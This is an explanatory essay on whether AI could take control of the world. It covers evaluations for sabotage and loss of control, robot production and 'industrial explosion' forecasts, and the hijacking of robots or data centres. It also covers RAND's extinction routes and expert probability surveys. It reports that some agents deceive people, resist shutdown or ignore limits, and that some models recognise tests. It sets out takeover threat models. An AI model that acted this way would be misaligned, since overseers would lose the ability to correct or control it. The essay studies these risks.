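In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Such results attract less attention than dramatic failures, but a fair assessment has to include them and ask how well each experiment measures what it is supposed to measure.

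*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies for evidence of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including self-preservation, strategic deception, and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study actually measured the property, covered all of it, and produced results that would apply outside the experiment.

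They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. Six of the eight properties, including self-preservation, received the same rating. Deception had the broadest support, while the evidence on self-copying was contradictory. The most widespread weakness was that no study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

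The eighth property was situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The reviewers found slightly more evidence against it than for it. That finding already looks dated, because they assessed studies of models available up to mid-2025, and more recent models often recognise that they are in a test. The cut-off also excluded the July 2026 incident, which supplies some of the real-world evidence that the earlier studies lacked. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings may lag behind the technology. They also point out that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, and that even these studies gave only weak support.

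The experiments and incidents described here show that some agents will deceive people, resist a shutdown or ignore limits to finish an ordinary task, and that training and clear orders can make this much rarer. None involved a machine trying to gain lasting control over people. These findings are better evidence for the first steps of the takeover argument than existed when Zador and LeCun dismissed the argument in 2019, but they fall far short of showing that machines would seek to rule.

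Experiments may never close that gap completely. Uuk and colleagues note that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible to run. A realistic test of whether an AI would seize a power grid, for example, would have to give it the chance to do so. AISI's test came close to real conditions because it allowed internet access, which Anthropic says is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity testing. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic, but an agent without internet access has one more clue that it is being tested.

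## Could machines get the physical means to take control?

An AI system that set out to take control would need machines to act through, and the world still has few humanoid robots. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites the research firm Omdia's count of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a somewhat higher figure. In the first half of 2026, shipments more than tripled from a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. These two counts differ mostly in their figures for AgiBot and Unitree, two Chinese companies that together make about three quarters of the world's humanoids.

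A Chinese industry committee claimed in a report presented at a Beijing robot conference that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in those six months, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Neither research firm's figure comes close. Counterpoint's total passed 38,000 only at the end of September, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

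Few of these robots do heavy work. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research or the collection of training data. About 19% served or guided customers, while 13% went to factories and 5% to warehouses, or roughly 4,000 industrial robots in total. Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, but that presumably includes robots hired out to dance in shopping centres. IT Home reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, and that factory and warehouse projects are still at the trial stage.

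Other kinds of robot are far more common. Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling.

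| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Manufacturers make about a thousand drones for every humanoid. Armed drones already kill people, but a drone can't run a power station or repair another drone. To keep control, machines would need a great many robots able to do the physical work that people do now.

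### Factories that build factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, explains how the number of such robots might grow very quickly. An industrial explosion is very fast physical growth that begins once robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to be slower at first. A developer can run millions of copies of a finished program at once, but manufacturing millions of humanoids would take years, even with a perfect design.

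The explosion would begin with human workers. AI could watch them through the cameras and microphones on their phones, advise them on each task, and reorganise the whole factory around what it learned. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could also double the manual workforce. Davidson and Hadshar expect these changes together to raise physical output about tenfold without any new robots. This seems optimistic. Some firms are productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two gains probably overlap.

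After that, further growth would require robots to replace the workers. The factories would need to be able to reproduce as a group without people, but no single robot would have to build a copy of itself. One factory might make motors, another the machines that wind the motors, and another the steel for both. Many of the robots might be humanoids at first, because people designed today's equipment for human hands, but later factories could use whatever shapes worked best.

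Large machines would eventually reach a limit on how fast they could build anything, and engineers would turn to much smaller ones, since small things can generally copy themselves faster. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that floating duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours, and one species of bacterium can double in less than ten minutes. But nobody knows how to design a machine that copies itself as fast as a fruit fly and can also rebuild an economy. Soares's takeover scenario relies on microscopic machines from the start, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect them to come last.

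### Two routes to a doubling time of a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robot factories could multiply at first, with today's physical technology but plenty of AI to direct it. One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar leave out the cost of labour, but they expect factories without people to make up for this by running day and night. They also think AI managers could make the process two to four times as fast, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

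Their other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price spreads the cost of the factory over a ten-year life. Doubling the number of robots in months would require building new factories first, and building them in a hurry would cost much more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

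The two methods support each other less than they seem to, because both start with a period of up to two years based on present costs and shorten it by assuming that AI would be a much better or cheaper manager. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes nearly the same calculation as the second method, with a $50,000 salary and a robot worth five workers. It arrives at a period of months because it leaves out the time needed to build factories.

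Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their summary gives the robot's payback period as both about a year and "a few years". For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

### Binder's calculation from what industries buy

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), bases his estimate on American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, they show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aeroplane. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

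The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used it to work out how quickly industry could rearm. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017 and divide the economy into about 400 industries.

Growth is slow today because nobody can manufacture workers. A company that doubled its machines without doubling its staff would leave many of the machines idle. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces things that have worn out. If robots could do the work, factories could make workers too. The economy could then put nearly all its output into more factories, power stations and robots to run them.

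The principle is easiest to see in an economy that makes only machines. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $80 worth of new machines a year, after paying for materials and replacing whatever wears out. If all of these go straight into production, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about ten months. (The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate.)

A real economy has to keep hundreds of products in balance, because a steel mill needs cranes and a crane needs steel. Binder's more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* handles this with a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised. In simplified notation, the balance is

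x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, Ax is the part used up as materials, Dx is the part that replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The calculation finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g. That mix has a lot of machinery, metal and construction, and very few restaurants.

Binder finds a doubling time of about 14 months if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, or nine months if they run nonstop. These figures allow for more expensive mining and for delays in finishing buildings. They assume AI can do all human work, but include no other new technology.

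He expects robots to be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 humanoid that does $30 worth of work an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, so the speed of growth depends much more on how fast industry can produce everything else. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. But *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* finds that, if factories ran at today's pace, such a rise would lengthen the doubling time from about 15 months at his central costs to just over two years.

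People would presumably want to consume some of the output. Binder estimates the economy would double every 20 months if they consumed half of it. A reader of the technical version asked who would want so many goods, since production should grow only as fast as people want more things, as long as they are in control. Another reader answered that there is no limit to how much people can spend on an arms race. Both points seem right. An economy that puts nearly everything into more machinery does little for the people living in it, so growth near Binder's maximum is most likely if countries are competing for power or if people are no longer in control.

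### From 75,000 robots to a billion

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and analysts expect them to ship between 50,000 and 60,000 in 2026. With a few thousand older ones, that would bring the total to roughly 75,000. This number would have to double 14 times to pass a billion, or about one humanoid for every eight people. That would take 14 years if it doubled every year, but more than 80 if it doubled every six years, as the total number of robots in the world most recently did.

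Having ten times as many humanoids today would bring a robot army only about three doublings closer, so the doubling time matters more than this year's shipments to anyone worried about one.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shorten because robots will become cheaper as factories gain experience. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the stock. If it doubled after every three, starting from one doubling of the stock a year, there would be a billion humanoids in less than six years. The last doubling would take about three weeks, and mines and power stations would have to keep up. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any essential equipment that did not become cheaper at a similar rate could slow the overall growth.

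Fourteen years could also be too long because human workers can help build the early robots, just as they build tens of millions of cars a year. Binder modelled this in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which starts from today's economy and projects how it would change after full automation. With factories running around the clock, the model gives about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

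Energy would grow more slowly at first because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations are expensive to build. Under Binder's milder assumptions, it would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These forecasts all start when AI can do everything people do, which may be far off.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Binder gives good reasons to think that AGI would make robots much more useful, though he wrote in August that current systems were not close to AGI and that he had tried and failed to automate his own job. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so existing machinery can do skilled work under competent control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, which partly answers Brooks's doubts about dexterity. But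 these people have spent their lives handling objects, and it isn't certain that an AI could learn the same things from recordings.

The input-output tables don't show whether AGI will arrive. Grilo (2026) similarly argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this, saying in his technical version that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

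Automation might also leave a few tasks for people to do. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people released from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That would work for a simple task such as picking up dropped screws, but most people would need years of training before they could repair the machines that make computer chips.

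It is also uncertain how widely humanoids will be adopted. Chan quotes a venture capitalist who says their uses are still too limited for companies to really begin mass production. China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in 2025, and its government warned of a bubble. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, existing supply chains could support hundreds of thousands of humanoids, but no one has yet built one that is capable, efficient and safe. We can't infer much from weak demand for today's limited robots about demand for robots that could do nearly any manual job.

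Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if such robots appeared and demand surged at the end of 2027. They looked at how production responded to past emergencies. American fighter plane production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually more than two years in the West. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so these figures describe the years before an industrial explosion could begin.

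The most immediate bottleneck for humanoid robots is the supply of reducers, precise sets of gears that turn speed into force. Each large joint needs one because motors spin fast but weakly. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, around 30 times the 2025 output. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise the supply of reducers another 10 to 30 times by 2030.

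Chips may be a harder problem. A reader of Binder's technical version argued that extra money might not be enough to double the production of advanced chips every year, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder was sceptical, since chips would be a small share of the equipment needed, but he said he hadn't studied the question in detail. Even a component that makes up a small share of the cost can limit production if the equipment doesn't work without it.

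Raw materials look less likely to stop growth. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times the present size with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder estimates that switching to solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

Governments could also forbid the expansion. Binder thinks this would be very hard, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer and better armed than one that didn't. If two economies double every year, the one with a two-year head start produces four times as much. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep the technology from everyone else.

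A recent American rule supports part of this argument. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made ground robots. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026) reports that the rule covers unreleased models of humanoids, robot dogs and most robot vacuum cleaners. The Commission is expected to exempt many suppliers outside China, according to ARY News' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026).

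Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, so the ban could seriously slow adoption in the United States. But the ban is partly meant to bring manufacturing back to the country, and if it succeeds, there will be two large robot industries instead of one. The rule shows that governments are willing to give up cheap robots for security, which Binder may underestimate, but so far they are worried about each other rather than about machines taking control.

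Delay matters more for the risk of a takeover than Binder's argument suggests. He points out that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with this uncertainty. That is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. But if people are trying to make sure that the AI directing the factories is trustworthy, a few extra years of testing could decide whether they succeed.

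Companies and governments would own the robots, so even a billion of them would not amount to a takeover. A misaligned AI would gain from an industrial explosion only if people put it in charge of the factories. This could easily happen, because Davidson, Hadshar and Binder all expect AI to do management as well as manual work. Once robots could mine, build and make repairs on their own, machines would also no longer need people to keep them running.

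### Taking over machines that people built

Machines might not need to wait for an industrial explosion if they could seize robots that people have already built. The Decoder describes several security flaws that the American government cited to justify its import ban. In early 2026, a vulnerability in one category of foreign robots gave outsiders access to thousands of devices in people's homes, including their live cameras, microphones and floor plans. Another flaw, in certain humanoids, let an attacker take control of a robot and use it to search for others nearby. The government warned that this could have produced a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots that spreads by itself. In April 2025, security researchers also found an apparent built-in backdoor in Chinese robot dogs that gave full access to their cameras and controls.

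The government was arguing for a trade restriction, so it had a reason to choose alarming examples. The Decoder doesn't report any case of someone using the humanoid flaw to hijack robots on a large scale. But the general problem doesn't depend on where robots are made. Robots connect to networks and receive software updates remotely, so a single fault can affect every robot of the same model. AgiBot and Unitree make about three quarters of the world's humanoids, so an attacker might be able to reach most of them by breaking into just those two companies' systems.

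AI systems are also getting better at finding such faults. Binder notes that the American government temporarily restricted the export of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of the model's hacking abilities. Manufacturers can use the same abilities to find and repair faults before anyone exploits them, but this works only if they look for faults and owners install the repairs. The American government says that some countries forbid companies to tell their customers about security flaws.

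An AI that hijacked every humanoid robot in the world today would control about 75,000 machines, many of them used as dancers, guides or laboratory robots. It could use them to frighten people, spy on them and injure some. Hijacked drones or military robots could do far more damage, but all these machines still depend on people for power and parts. Seizing existing machines could therefore cause a disaster much sooner than an industrial explosion could, but lasting control would still require a supply of new ones.

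That would change if robots did most of the work in mines, factories and power stations, because a hijacker could then take over the supply chain along with the robots. In the model behind Binder's calculation, the AI that directs the robots runs in data centres, not in their bodies. An AI that controlled those data centres would not have to break into the robots one by one. People could try to stop the robots by cutting their connections. Robots that ran their AI on board would be harder to stop, and ARY News reports that Unitree is working with Nvidia to put one of its most advanced chips inside a robot.

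## How likely is it, and how much would be destroyed?

Hijacked robots could kill a great many people and still leave most of humanity alive. More than eight billion people live in cities, deserts and mountains and on remote islands. To wipe out humanity, the robots would have to reach every group able to survive on its own. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines whether an AI could cause human extinction, but not whether one would try.

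### What it would take to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team was sceptical and started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. It tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, which many people already regard as threats to human existence. The study's conclusions therefore don't cover speculative inventions such as Soares's microscopic machines.

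The team doesn't think an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The team was more worried about disease. It concluded that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, and that the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But deliberate warming with much more potent gases could leave them nowhere to go, if an AI could organise the gases' production without international monitors noticing.

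The hypothesis did not really hold up, because the team couldn't rule out two of the three routes, though both would be immensely difficult. Vermeer says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and RAND concluded that an AI would need to do four things to complete one. It would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without human maintenance after society collapsed, in order to kill the people who were still alive.

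No AI in 2026 can keep running without people, who still supply its power and parts, but an industrial explosion could change that. An AI might not have to aim at human extinction to cause it. Sailors helped wipe out the dodo without meaning to, by hunting it and bringing animals that ate its eggs. A machine that took over farmland and energy for some other purpose might likewise kill people without aiming to, though to kill everyone it would have to take nearly everything they needed.

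Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or trick a few into building weapons, and it could try again if an attempt failed. This seems right if the AI's control is permanent. But this kind of extinction would have to follow a takeover, so it can be no more likely than the takeover itself.

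Soares still considers literal extinction the most likely outcome, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that a designed virus would probably fail, because if such designs usually worked, designing drugs would be very easy. Larsen's scenario explains how an AI without hands could get a virus made, but it doesn't answer Xing's point, because human laboratories also fail most of the time.

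### Killing many is much easier

*Extinction of the human species* argues that a catastrophe would end humanity only if it killed virtually everyone before people could respond and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would not have to meet any of these conditions. A machine could cause such a disaster by mistake, like Wiener's war-game player, or because somebody ordered it to. It would need control of something dangerous for only a short time.

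A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, roughly ten times as many as died in the Second World War. A disaster that killed that many would be the deadliest event in history, but about 7.5 billion people would remain, as many as were alive ten years ago. If they recovered, philosophers would not call it an existential catastrophe. The fear of partial destruction is better founded than the fear of extinction. A disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity can't be less likely than extinction, because extinction would also kill that many, and there are many more ways for it to happen.

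Ruling the survivors would be harder for machines than causing a single disaster, because they would have to stay in charge for good, but easier than killing everyone.

Much smaller disasters are even more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the latest survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems, all of which could cause such an event without an AI trying to rule humans.

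### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its surveys are among the largest of their kind. Its latest results appeared in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of them qualified for the analysis.

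The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania quotes quartiles from a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, which show that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

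In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion near the middle can move the median from one round number to the next.

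Both figures cover subjugation as well as extinction, so a respondent who expected humans to be subjugated but comfortable could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. The question also had no deadline, so someone who thinks the danger is 300 years away could reasonably answer 10% and feel no urgency.

The low response rate could bias the results either way. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. But the leading companies now publish less, so the survey probably includes too few of their researchers, some of whom are very worried. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

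More recent surveys are smaller or ask vaguer questions. In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But "major risk" is a vague term, and almost half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term.

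*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their 10% estimate agrees with the researchers' latest median, but this adds little evidence because the models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates.

### What forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports the median forecasts from spring 2026. Experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Superforecasters gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

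The Forecasting Research Institute had put a similar question to both kinds of forecaster in 2022, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Group and date of answers | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.1% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| AI Impacts researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
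| AI Impacts researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |

The experts' figure fell from 12% to 5%, but the institute had asked different people, so the fall doesn't show that experts became less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 has hardly changed. Their figure for 2030 has risen from 0.01% to 0.1%, although much less time is left.

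These forecasts aren't estimates of a robot takeover. Panel members mentioned engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as an AI that turned on humanity, and one wrote that the most plausible routes to so many deaths would probably involve human decisions. But the question leaves out a takeover in which few people die, which helps explain how AI Impacts' researchers could give a higher figure for an outcome that sounds worse.

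The panel also considered an outcome closer to rule by the owners of robots. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That is five times the group's estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, even though the period is ten years shorter.

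### From LeCun to Yampolskiy

People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of doom p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01%, Bengio at 20%, Karnofsky at 50% and Yudkowsky at above 95%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

Some of these people are estimating the chance of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Their deadlines and conditions differ too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Irving's estimate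 could be the more pessimistic of the two if he expects regulation.

A forecast's time frame easily gets lost when others repeat it. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but its summary says "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives the time frame as "by 2030" while criticising the number for sounding more scientific than it is. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% over four.

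Shendruk mainly objects that no data support these figures, and some of the people who give them agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios reports that he said anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These remarks are consistent, because Hinton can be unable to calculate the risk and still see no good reason to call it negligible.

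Nearly all of this concern is about future machines. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Agents have become much better at long tasks since the report came out in February. Its finding is therefore a reason to doubt that a takeover was possible in early 2026, but it is weak evidence about whether one will be possible in 2030.

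### Why the numbers differ so much

Few people who consider AI risk negligible spend their careers on it, so specialists as a group will tend to give high estimates even if the evidence is weak. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, often by starting from how frequently similar things had happened before. Nobody knows how well this method works for predictions about the year 2100, or about machines unlike any that have existed.

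Experts also know very different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Someone can know how to train a model without having considered the argument about instrumental goals, though some experts who have considered it, such as LeCun, don't accept it.

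Some of the disagreement is about whether AI will become powerful enough for the danger to arise. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Forecasters on the 2026 panel also disagreed, much as Carlsmith and Soares do, about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI killed a tenth of humanity.

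The form of a question can affect the answers even more than who gives them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* describes an experiment that the institute published in 2023. Members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Many people seem to use 5% to mean "very unlikely", and the examples of rare events may have pulled the other answers down.

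Wording affects researchers' answers too. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this a 50% chance by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is very hard to justify. Their answers about extinction or disempowerment were much steadier, with a mean of about 18% both for the main version of the question and for all three versions combined. But all of these estimates were in per cent, so they don't show how researchers would answer in odds.

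### What such a number can support

Even the panel's lowest estimate justifies a good deal of effort to reduce the risk. The superforecasters gave a 0.1% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people, by 2030. Multiplying the two gives 830,000 expected deaths, so a precaution that halved the risk would be worth as much as one certain to save 415,000 lives. Someone who thinks the risk is ten times lower would still have reason to pay for such a precaution if it were cheap.

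The researchers who gave AI Impacts these estimates disagree about whether to slow down. Portfolio reports that when the survey asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, about 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The estimates are also too rough for models that calculate the highest risk worth taking. If that cutoff is 5%, we need to know whether the risk is 2% or 10%, and we can't tell from the existing estimates.

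For a particular decision, how much it would change the risk matters more than the total risk. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. This doesn't show that a law slowing AI would cut the risk by eight percentage points. Progress might also be slow because powerful AI is harder to build than expected, which would make the world safer without any law. But the comparison is still more useful than a single estimate of the total risk, because people can partly control how fast AI progresses.

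A low forecast can also mislead if it assumes that people will respond to the danger. One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Citing their optimism as a reason not to ban or restrict it would be a mistake, like cancelling a measles vaccination campaign because doctors expect few cases.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. An estimate for 2100 can't be tested soon, but people can at least agree on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this with 22 participants in two groups, a worried one that put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical one that put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions whose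 answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most.

RAND's four conditions could serve a similar purpose, since people can watch for machines that deceive their overseers or run factories without human help before they agree on a probability. Vermeer doubts that probability estimates are much use to policymakers. In Scientific American he recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Better surveillance would save lives whether the next pandemic was started by a machine, started by a person or natural in origin.

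## The view that progress justifies the risk

Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still want to build it. One reason is that AI might cure diseases that are killing people now. Robots could also end poverty and drudgery, and a country that refuses them may lose to one that doesn't. A few thinkers go further and would be content for machines to take over from humans.

### Standing still also kills

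The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who generalised the argument from instrumental goals, has also made a detailed case for accepting large risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A healthy person who puts the revolver down is safe, but without superintelligence everyone will still die eventually, as about 170,000 people do every day.

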